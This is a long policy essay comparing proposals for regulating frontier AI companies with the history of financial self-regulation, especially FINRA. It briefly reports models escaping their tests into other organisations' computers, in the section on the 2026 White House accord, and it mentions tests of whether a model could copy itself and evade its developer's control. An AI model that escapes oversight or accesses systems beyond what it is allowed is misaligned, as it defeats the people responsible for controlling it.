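On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. According to the hearing record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he wanted a new agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, including a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent experts would audit the results. Altman said the licences were meant for much more powerful future systems, not the models of the day.

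The industry was divided over Altman's proposal. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted existing regulators to set rules for particular uses of AI, such as in elections. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, backed Altman's proposal a few days later, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*.

One exchange at the hearing attracted particular criticism. Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed. "I love my current job," Altman said. Kennedy asked whether anyone else would be, and Altman offered to send recommendations.

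Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who was then at Stanford University, replied in the Financial Times with *We need to keep CEOs away from AI regulation* (2023). She asked readers to imagine the chief executive of JPMorgan telling Congress that finance was too complex for legislators, so banks should decide how to prevent money laundering and how much liquidity to hold. "He would be laughed out of the room," she wrote, adding that voters would bring up the financial crisis. Larry Elliott, the Guardian's economics editor, also cited the banks in a column about AI. Steele (2026) was still using the comparison against newer proposals in a September article for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank.

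Schaake's scene is less far-fetched than she intended. The big banks' lobby made much the same case for letting banks use their own risk models, and the Basel Committee agreed. Nobody ridiculed the argument, because it was partly right and because hardly anyone outside banking was listening.

But Altman had asked for a government agency with the power to shut a company down, which no bank requested before 2008. The scene fits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, much better. Schaake criticises Schmidt for maintaining that only the companies could develop safeguards, because governments lacked the expertise. She answers that legislators regulate farming and medicine without being experts in either. By January 2024 Schmidt had moved closer to Clark and Hadfield's position, and he proposed a market of competing AI testing companies in the Wall Street Journal.

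Schaake's better argument was about the companies' conduct. Within days of the Senate hearing, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's planned AI Act, then withdrew the threat. In an interview with the Rockefeller Foundation, Schaake called the companies' appeals for regulation "calculated, and not necessarily genuine". In May 2025, Altman took a different position, telling another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. By then the companies faced American competitors with cheaper models, strong Chinese rivals and a president who opposed regulation. Nobody can know whether Altman's earlier appeal was sincere, and these conditions could explain the change either way.

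### Promises instead of rules

Congress did not create the agency. Instead, in July 2023, the White House announced voluntary promises from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, they promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to protect the models from theft and to share information about risks. They also pledged to work with standards-setting bodies, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). ANSI coordinates American standards, so it had an interest in that pledge.

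The commitments resembled the SEC's voluntary programme for investment banks but were weaker, because the AI companies did not agree to regular inspections. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-teaming results to the government, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, examined whether companies had kept their word. It scored 16 companies, including some that had signed later, on what each had made public. The average was about half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting models from theft. A company may guard its models well without disclosing how, so the study measures disclosure more than conduct, though the public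 had no other way to check.

The companies' defenders could answer that good internal governance makes outside rules less urgent. OpenAI had gone further than most by giving control to a non-profit board that owed its duty to humanity, not to investors. Greenspan had trusted bankers to protect their shareholders, whereas OpenAI's founders had tried to build an organization that did not depend on the profit motive.

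In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days. Two of the directors who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. They wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand pressure from profit incentives, and that governments had to step in. They also wanted policymakers to act independently of the leading companies when writing the rules, and warned that badly designed rules could shield those companies from smaller rivals.

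Two members of the new board, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, replied in the same magazine, citing an outside law firm's review that found the old board had not acted out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. Summers, as a Treasury official, had opposed Brooksley Born's inquiry into derivatives. The reply is relevant to whether Altman deserved to be fired, but it does not affect Toner and McCauley's main point, because a board with full legal authority over its chief executive could not make its decision last a week. OpenAI is only one company, but few others had given their directors even that much independence from investors.

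### The European rules and their authors

AI companies tried to influence the EU's AI Act while it was being written. The first draft, in 2021, put strict duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. Legislators then considered whether general-purpose models, which can serve thousands of uses, should count as high-risk themselves. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had sent EU officials a paper the previous September arguing that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 set separate, lighter duties for general-purpose models instead of treating them as inherently high-risk.

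The Parliament's text matched what OpenAI had asked for in TIME's documents, but that does not show that OpenAI caused the change. Google and Microsoft had argued for much the same thing, and so had people with no stake in the companies, since a model that drafts birthday messages and also screens job applicants carries very different risks in each use. Still, OpenAI was publicly asking Congress for licences while privately asking Brussels for a narrower law, and members of Congress had no way of knowing that when Altman testified.

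European executives campaigned too, signing an open letter in June 2023 that warned the Act would set Europe back. Georg Ringe, a legal scholar in Hamburg, told Fortune (2023) that big companies would cope and start-ups would bear the burden. Not all smaller firms thought lighter rules would help them. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, wrote in TIME that an alliance of 45,000 small and medium-sized digital businesses wanted rules for the underlying models, while France's Mistral, Germany's Aleph Alpha and a handful of American giants did not. If the law exempted model developers, the legal burden would fall on the small firms that built products with their models. The final Act, adopted in 2024, kept duties for developers of general-purpose models and added stricter ones for the most powerful models. This is consistent with Young's finding about Basel that lobbies do worse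 when businesses disagree.

Much of the Act's detail was still unwritten. The Act leaves its technical standards to a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members on the committee, of whom 55 percent worked for companies or consultancies and 9 percent came from civil society. Some consultants may have no AI companies as clients, so the 55 percent figure probably overstates the industry's share somewhat.

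CEN and CENELEC describe their process as open and based on consensus. National standards bodies cast the votes that adopt a standard, and the EU pays for groups representing consumers and workers to attend. These safeguards stop any one company from pushing a text through alone. But consensus lets a determined minority delay a text, and a committee seat takes months of unpaid work. Clark and Hadfield point out that large companies make that work part of an employee's job. Finance had a similar imbalance. Hadfield and Clark cite research showing that industry groups sent 60 to 65 percent of the responses to consultations by the body that writes American accounting standards.

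Some critics object less to the number of company employees on standards committees than to the questions the committees have to settle. A 2021 international standards document on bias in AI lists statistical measures of whether a system treats groups differently. But courts decide whether a hiring tool discriminates unlawfully, by weighing evidence against law and precedent. Engineers who choose one measure over another are making part of that decision, and voters cannot remove them if they choose badly.

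The committee missed the European Commission's April 2025 deadline for the standards. That July, more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act. In November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were not ready, and legislators agreed in May 2026. The duties for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products moved to August 2028. Nothing suggests that committee members stalled on purpose, and consensus among volunteers is slow anyway. But as with the Ford letter, officials suspended a legal duty when private bodies had not produced something companies needed to comply with it.

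For general-purpose models, the Commission instead appointed independent academics and other experts to write a code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. About a thousand people and organisations took part, but the Act gave them unequal roles. The EU's AI Office could invite model developers to "participate" in drawing up the code, while civil society could "support the process". Developers got their own workshops with the experts, and Corporate Europe Observatory complained in April 2025 that other participants had much less access. Libgober's study of the Federal Reserve gives some reason to take that complaint seriously, since early meetings there seem to have mattered much more than written comments.

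The finished code, published in July 2025, nevertheless requires developers of the most powerful models to bring in independent outside evaluators before release, which they had not been legally obliged to do. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The developer chooses the evaluator and first judges whether an exception applies, though the AI Office can question that judgment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, calling the code an overreach. Meta's refusal is modest evidence that the code was not written to suit every company.

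### Influence without a seat

Most of the influence that worries specialists happens outside drafting committees. Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts named agenda-setting, which means steering what legislators regard as the problem, in 15 of the interviews, and direct advocacy such as lobbying in 13. They named the capture of academics, who may depend on companies for money and computing power, in ten interviews and companies' control over information in nine. In seven, they mentioned the cultural capture that Kwak had described among bank regulators.

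Schaake had made the point about agendas a year earlier, when she argued that executives' talk of human extinction drew attention away from discrimination that AI was already causing. Barring companies from committees would not affect this kind of influence. The interviews show which channels of influence experts notice, but not how much any of them changed policy. People who agree to be interviewed about capture are also likely to think it happens. The experts mostly feared that industry influence would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others.

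Technology investors feared that AI regulation would favor established companies. In September 2023 the venture capitalist Bill Gurley gave a talk on regulatory capture at a conference run by the *All-In* podcast. He credited Silicon Valley's success to its being 2,851 miles from Washington, and received a standing ovation (Fortune, 2023). The investors who joined him on stage then attacked the idea of regulating AI. Their argument was close to Stigler's, in which established companies welcome rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow.

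David Sacks, one of the podcast's hosts, became President Trump's adviser on AI. In October 2025 Jack Clark, who had co-written a plan designed to resist regulatory capture and was by then Anthropic's head of policy, published an essay about his fears of the technology. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

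Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded in a public statement a week later. He wrote that the company preferred a single national standard to a patchwork of state laws. It had supported California's new AI safety law, SB 53, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main duties. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to hurt them.

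The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, because a licence can't price out small rivals if it doesn't apply to them. It does not fully clear Anthropic of self-interest, though. SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Anthropic already published such policies, so the law probably costs it less than it costs a large competitor that did not. By Carpenter and Moss's test, Sacks had shown that Anthropic lobbied and might gain, but not that the law served the public worse than having no law. That is the hardest part of the test, and critics of AI companies also tend to skip it.

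Most of the industry's political money in 2025 went toward opposing strict AI rules. That August, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political fund that began with more than $100 million and opposed strict state rules on AI. A company seeking the kind of protection Stigler described would be unlikely to pay to stop the rules. Critics could more plausibly accuse such a company of what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, which fits the banks before 2008.

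## 2026: AI companies propose a self-regulator like the one for stockbrokers

In 2026 three of the largest frontier developers, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, began planning their own regulator, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. They first wanted the government to supervise it. By the autumn they were planning to go ahead without a supervisor, and the White House had settled for a voluntary accord under which each company hires its own auditor. FINRA and its predecessor have operated since 1939, so the idea can be judged by their long record.

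### How FINRA works

A firm must join FINRA to trade securities for the American public, and its brokers must register there too. Unlike a member of a trade association, a firm that dislikes a FINRA rule cannot quit and stay in business. According to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

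Compulsory membership also limits a firm's ability to pressure its regulator by threatening to leave. Before 2008, a savings bank such as Washington Mutual could have moved to another agency and taken its fees with it, but a stockbroker cannot switch.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, while industry governors must have a current or recent one. Despite the public majority, the industry can still lead the board. FINRA re-elected Scott Curtis, the chief operating officer of the brokerage firm Raymond James, as its chair in July 2026 (Randall, 2026, *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg*).

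A major new rule goes through four stages:

1. FINRA's staff draft it, with advice from committees of people who work at member firms, and often ask the members to comment.
2. The board votes on it.
3. FINRA files it with the SEC, which publishes it for anyone to comment on.
4. The SEC approves or rejects it, usually within a few months. If the SEC has not decided after 240 days, the law treats the rule as approved.

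Minor changes to FINRA's rules take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. The SEC can also rewrite the rules on its own initiative, though it rarely does. Once in force, the rules bind members like law.

FINRA's staff examine firms and investigate complaints. FINRA can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it, or permanently bar it or one of its brokers from the business. The accused can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. Member firms have long complained that this process favours FINRA. In July 2026, FINRA seemed open to outside recommendations to give firms more information and more chances to defend themselves, according to Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*.

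### FINRA's record

The worst scandal in the history of the system concerned prices on the Nasdaq stock market. In the early 1990s dealers there quoted prices in eighths of a dollar and earned the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz looked at 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares and found that for 70 of them, including Apple's, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth. If every dealer uses only even eighths, the spread is at least a quarter of a dollar. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth.

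Christie and Schultz asked whether the dealers were colluding. Newspapers reported the study that May, and dealers in several of the largest shares began quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar almost immediately. The Justice Department later found that traders had phoned to complain to rivals who narrowed their spreads, and it settled with 24 firms in 1996. Investors' lawsuits cost the dealers about $1 billion.

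The dealers' regulator was the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which became FINRA in 2007 when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. In 1996 the SEC concluded that NASD had failed to enforce its own rules and that the dealers had too much influence over it. NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years and to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board. The board change led to the majority that outside members hold on FINRA's board today.

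This case meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture better than most in finance. NASD's rules already set out what the public interest required, and the telephone calls show what the dealers did. Two professors found the pattern in price data that NASD and the SEC had all along. SEC supervision did not prevent the scandal, but it allowed the SEC to impose a remedy afterwards.

Bernard Madoff's fraud is weaker evidence against self-regulation, although critics cite it more often. Madoff paid old investors with new investors' money until December 2008, when his clients' statements showed about $65 billion that mostly did not exist. He had been chairman of the Nasdaq market, which NASD owned, and NASD regularly examined his brokerage firm. But the fraud was in his money-management business, over which NASD and FINRA had no authority. The SEC did have authority and received detailed warnings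 for years, but it never checked whether his trades had taken place. After the fraud was exposed, FINRA set up an office for whistleblowers, and its own review found that its examiners had still come across facts that deserved a closer look.

Thomas argues that a dozen AI companies would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers, among whom a Madoff can hide. But Madoff was one of the best-known men on Wall Street, and his standing probably made examiners less suspicious.

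In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold a majority on its board, according to *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), an article in Bureaucracy Times, a small website that covers federal agencies. The change would undo the main reform of 1996. People who want to copy FINRA for AI usually name the public majority as its chief protection against capture. If the SEC agrees, they will be recommending a safeguard that FINRA no longer requires.

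### From a law student's article to the Treasury

Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed a FINRA for AI on 29 April 2026. He argued that a company that tests its models for longer releases them later and loses customers. Anthropic had recently dropped a guarantee about the safety of new models, saying it made little sense to bind itself alone while rivals raced ahead. If every developer had to belong to one body and follow its rules, he reasoned, caution would slow them all equally.

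In Thomas's example, a developer's new model scores above a set threshold on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The body's rules then require more tests. If the results are poor, the developer must fix the model or withhold it. If it releases the model anyway, the body can suspend the model and impose fines. He thought the Frontier Model Forum, a group through which most of the leading developers already discuss safety, could become this body. Congress would have to make membership compulsory and create an agency to supervise the forum.

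Meanwhile, the government was improvising its oversight of AI models. Around the start of June, President Trump signed an order creating a 30-day window in which companies could let security agencies examine their most capable models before release. The review was voluntary and gave the government no power to block anything, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The same month, the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for a time, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at officials' request. Both companies called these demands excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations.

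This largely explains why the companies suddenly wanted a regulator. They had found that the government could stop a release without a settled procedure, so a body with published rules offered them certainty as well as safety. In June all three published plans for federal regulation. Google copied FINRA's structure for a new body it called a FARO. OpenAI wanted to build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department that already tests some models. Anthropic proposed a government agency, with outside assessors assigned to companies at random.

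On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing an American standards body for frontier AI. Independent technical experts would sit on its board and the federal government would oversee it. It would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Hassabis wanted it running by the end of the year. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan.

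Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal, which was now with the White House chief of staff. The new regulator would report to the SEC, and both Wall Street and the AI companies would have a larger part in setting standards. Banks wanted a say because they feared that new AI models would help criminals break into their systems. Bloomberg did not specify which tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do. Thomas points out that the SEC knows more than any other agency about supervising self-regulators but lacks the expertise and security clearances to test a model for biological or cyber threats. The SEC had much the same difficulty with the investment banks' risk models in 2004.

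A draft executive order to create the body then stalled. It did not win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Li (李) of the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, also summarising The Information's reporting, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Both accounts may be true, since the two men had easy access to the president. Li adds that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

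### A self-regulator without a supervisor

The three companies did as the White House asked. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a standards body that had grown out of Hassabis's proposal. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. They planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

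The Authority would set standards for outside testing before a model's release, for reporting safety incidents and for certifying auditors. It would also work out how companies should keep the safety promises they had already made. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself or leave that to CAISI, which some of them thought too small for the job. Nobody had said what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

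People under discussion to lead the Authority included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Friedberg, an investor who co-hosts the *All-In* podcast. The planners considered two people for scientific adviser: Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI. They had not yet approached everyone on the list. Advisers like these would make the Authority harder to dismiss as a front, but they would have little power if the founding companies could ignore its findings.

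The Authority resembles FINRA less than its founders suggest. Unlike FINRA, it would let members leave and would not need the SEC to approve its rules. Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, were not expected to be part of its first round of evaluations. So the Authority could not solve the problem Thomas started with, in which a careful company loses business to a careless one.

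It could also break antitrust law. Stockbrokers can legally agree on common standards through FINRA because Congress wrote the arrangement into statute, but three competitors who agreed privately to hold back their products would have no such protection. Thomas suggests that, as a stopgap, the president sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which can exempt companies from antitrust claims when they cooperate for national defence.

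### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The accord followed several incidents in which models had broken out of their tests and into other organisations' computers. Under its terms, as Mascellino (2026) describes them in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of control:

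- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord creates no legal duties, though it says that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "a start". David Sacks, who still advises Trump, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

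Under the accord, the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, while the government only follows their progress. A task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February, to decide how the government should handle the technology. At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI risks and discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Clayton knows the comparison with finance well because he chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

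The accord had set no deadlines, but the White House announced some on 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then.

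Oddly, each company must choose its auditor a month before it needs standards for the auditor to apply, and the company writes those standards itself. An auditor can report whether a company follows its rules without assessing whether the rules are good. SEC examiners are in the same position with the rating agencies.

As of 6 December, the pledges were still voluntary and the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord also doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, had raised that problem a month earlier in *Schellman CEO* (2026), which asks who audits the AI auditors. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but the question is a good one. Under the current plans, the Standards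 Authority would most likely audit them, and three of the audited companies are founding it.

The accord is a little stronger than the White House commitments of 2023, which had no auditor or board committee, but it gives the government no right to inspect. The board committee is the least tested part, and OpenAI set a poor precedent in 2023, when its board fired Sam Altman and he returned as chief executive within days.

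### Where the designs differ

The proposals share the FINRA label but give different people control of the board, the money and the decision to release a model.

| Design | Board | Who pays | Government supervisor | Who may block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, July | Independent majority of two or three seats | A levy on computing providers | A new agency built from CAISI | The self-regulator, with appeals to the supervisor and the courts |
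| Hassabis, July | Independent technical experts | Mostly the industry | Federal government | Nobody at first; later, testing becomes a condition of release |
| Bessent's plan, July | Not settled | Not settled | SEC | Not settled |
| Standards Authority, September | Not announced | Not announced | None | Nobody |
| White House accord, September | A committee of each company's own board | Each company | None with legal powers | The company itself |

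In April, Thomas proposed giving every developer a seat on the board. With a dozen developers, an independent majority would need at least 13 more people, making the board unwieldy. In July he proposed instead that developers jointly elect a few governors, so that no single company could push through a rule designed to hurt its rivals. An independent candidate would need majorities among both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. That would keep out people the industry does not respect, but it would also let the industry veto critics, and those it most wanted to keep out might be the most useful.

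He also proposed that technical staff, joined by experts on loan from the companies, write the rules and that the board accept or reject them. If the staff wrote nothing, the supervisor could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and impose its own if the result was inadequate. Thomas expects this threat to be the main reason rules get written, because companies would much prefer to write a rule themselves. The threat works only if the supervisor is willing to act, and before 2008 the Federal Reserve was unwilling to act on mortgages.

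Thomas would raise the money by charging the companies that rent out computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone who uses AI. This makes the funding less dependent on any one developer, but not on the industry, since Google is both a frontier developer and one of the largest sellers of computing power. Whether the law requires payment matters more than who pays, because nobody can withhold a legally required levy to punish an unwelcome finding.

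Only Thomas's design clearly specifies who could stop a dangerous model and how a developer could appeal. Under the others, the government would still have to rely on the blunt tools it used in June.

Anthropic's proposal for an agency that uses random assignment addresses a different weakness. Under the accord, an auditor that reports harsh findings may lose its client to a milder rival, as the rating agencies feared when sellers chose and paid them. If assessors are assigned to companies at random, they gain no business by being lenient. Senator Franken's board would have done something similar for ratings, but nobody tried it. The method needs a fairly large pool of qualified assessors. With only two or three, each would examine the same companies repeatedly and might hope for consulting work from them. Someone must also decide what the assessors should test, and under Anthropic's plan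 a public agency would do so.

Thomas has a serious argument against an agency. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, he writes, a president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so any agency will follow the politics of the day. The president can't dismiss the board of a private self-regulator. But a supervisor would still have to approve its rules, and the president could dismiss the supervisor. Thomas would limit the supervisor's edits by statute and let courts settle disputes, which would slow political interference but not prevent it. He also concedes that Congress could in theory give an agency everything he likes about a self-regulator, including high salaries, industry funding and faster rule-making, but he doubts it would because it never has.

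### Can a private body hold public power?

If membership is compulsory, expelling a company means shutting it down, or at least shutting down its frontier business. An article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that this makes the FINRA model unstable. American courts let private bodies help regulate only if public officials keep the final say. The more a private body can do to an unwilling company, the more supervision, procedure and review the Constitution requires, and these bring back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

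The article finds this pattern in FINRA's history. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, expected the exchanges to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". Congress widened the SEC's powers in 1975 because of gaps in enforcement, and the SEC has controlled more and more of the self-regulators' work since. In the Alpine Securities case, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track process to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Lawsuits over the private authority that regulates horse racing raise similar objections.

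The article proposes splitting the job among separate private bodies. One for cyber risks might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would define which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for all the bodies. The private bodies would write tests and run audits. A federal agency would make any decision to fine a company or block a model, or would quickly and independently review the decision before it took effect.

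The last part is persuasive and fits Thomas's design, which already allows appeals to the supervisor and the courts. The division by subject is harder to defend. The article lists loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction, among the real risks of frontier models, but no existing agency regulates that risk. The article also favors competing evaluators in each field and says Congress should guard against companies shopping for the most lenient one, as Countrywide did among bank regulators before 2008. A common minimum standard would help if someone checked the evaluators' results against it.

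History also supports the complaint about creeping federal control less than the article suggests. The Nasdaq dealers' price-fixing came to light almost twenty years after Congress strengthened the SEC, so if anything the SEC was supervising too little. Self-regulation has also kept its speed advantage under supervision, since FINRA can still put minor changes into effect the day it announces them. That matters for AI, where tests may need updating every few months.

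### Can the industry pay for its own standards?

A week after Hassabis's essay, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy raised a different objection in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Nguyen had been the chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi had advised the government's standards institute on AI. They accept that a body like FINRA is a reasonable choice, but compare developers who fund their own evaluators with bond sellers who paid for ratings. They also doubt that a majority of public governors is enough, because those governors may acquire conflicts of interest of their own over time.

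They propose separating three jobs that Hassabis would give to one body. AI companies would provide no money for writing the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The industry would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through an existing engineering group such as MLCommons. Evaluation, the third job, would have separate finances.

In his essay, Hassabis says he thinks most of the money has to come from industry, because testing frontier models takes enormous computing power and some of the most expensive engineers in the world. But under the Council proposal, outside money would pay only for the specifications, which are probably the cheapest part. Thomas puts the going rate for a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, so fifty full-time specialists would cost about $50 million a year. That is about 4 percent of what FINRA spends, and a government or a few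 foundations could afford it.

Independent funding would not guarantee independent standards. Most people who know how to write them work for the developers or used to, and companies hold much of the information needed for a good standard. American insurance regulators chose their own modellers in 2009 and still ended up with a weaker capital rule. But separate funding removes one way of influencing a standard, at a modest cost.

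Two other concerns in the Council paper show where AI differs from stockbroking. FINRA's examiners check fairly well-understood conduct, such as whether a broker kept records or overcharged a client, but there is no settled science for measuring what an AI model can do, and a certificate may be out of date once the developer alters the model. FINRA's findings have also never been national security secrets, but a body with early access to every leading model would learn new ways to attack computer networks and would become a prime target for foreign spies. Its supervisor would need staff with security clearance to read its findings. The body would also need a legal right of access to models, which companies now grant one release at a time under confidentiality agreements.

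### Is it a cartel?

The harshest criticism came from a competitor, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere. On 13 September he accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting."

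Thomas had already answered part of this. Small brokers may suffer from rules that big ones can afford, but a frontier model costs billions of dollars to build, so compliance costs would not decide who can enter the market. He would also let the supervisor, not the members, set the membership threshold. He suggests starting with any model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, a level only a handful of models had reached.

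The answer works for an American start-up, but less well for Cohere. Under Thomas's design, foreign developers would have to follow the rules without a vote or a seat on the board. He defends this by arguing that foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they had no part in writing, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American safety rules. A vote for a Canadian company would be much easier to justify, and an exception for allied countries would address much of Gomez's complaint. The Council's paper also says that allies in Europe and Asia will hesitate to accept standards from a body that American companies fund.

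Gomez's word also has an uncomfortable precedent in FINRA's past. Thomas argues that members of a self-regulator have good reason to enforce its rules, because each wants its rivals under scrutiny. The Nasdaq dealers did watch each other closely, but they phoned to discipline anyone who offered customers a better price. Whether AI developers would press each other towards caution or towards lenient rules depends on which costs them less.

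The Standards Authority is more exposed to this charge than a supervised body would be. FINRA must publish its proposed rules and justify them to the SEC, which can reject them, so an excluded competitor can object on the record to a public agency. A competitor who objected to one of the Authority's rules would have to send the objection to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

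## Should AI companies be kept out of the drafting? The arguments tested

Gomez objected to who would write the Standards Authority's rules, and a simple remedy would be to keep AI companies out of the drafting. Whether that would help depends on what the companies would otherwise be doing. They could give evidence by explaining their systems and handing over data, draft wording for others to consider, or help decide the final rule by voting on it. Several of the best-known arguments about exclusion are strong for one of these activities but weak for the others.

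### The case for keeping companies out

Critics usually argue by analogy with the banks. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. AI companies gain from rules that are weak or that keep out competitors.
2. People who draft a rule can hide such gains in its technical detail.
3. Regulators cannot spot them.
4. The public bears most of the loss when the rule fails.

The companies' lobbying partly supports the premise about gains. Branch (2025) testified to a House committee for Public Citizen that Congress was under pressure to override state AI laws, weaken regulators and give AI developers broad immunity. But by July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind roughly agreed that outsiders should test frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Their motives may be mixed. A City Journal article that favours self-regulation cites the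 law professor Aram Gavoor, who wrote that companies adopt voluntary governance partly to stave off government intervention. A company can also gain from a rule that is good for the public, as Anthropic may have done with California's SB 53.

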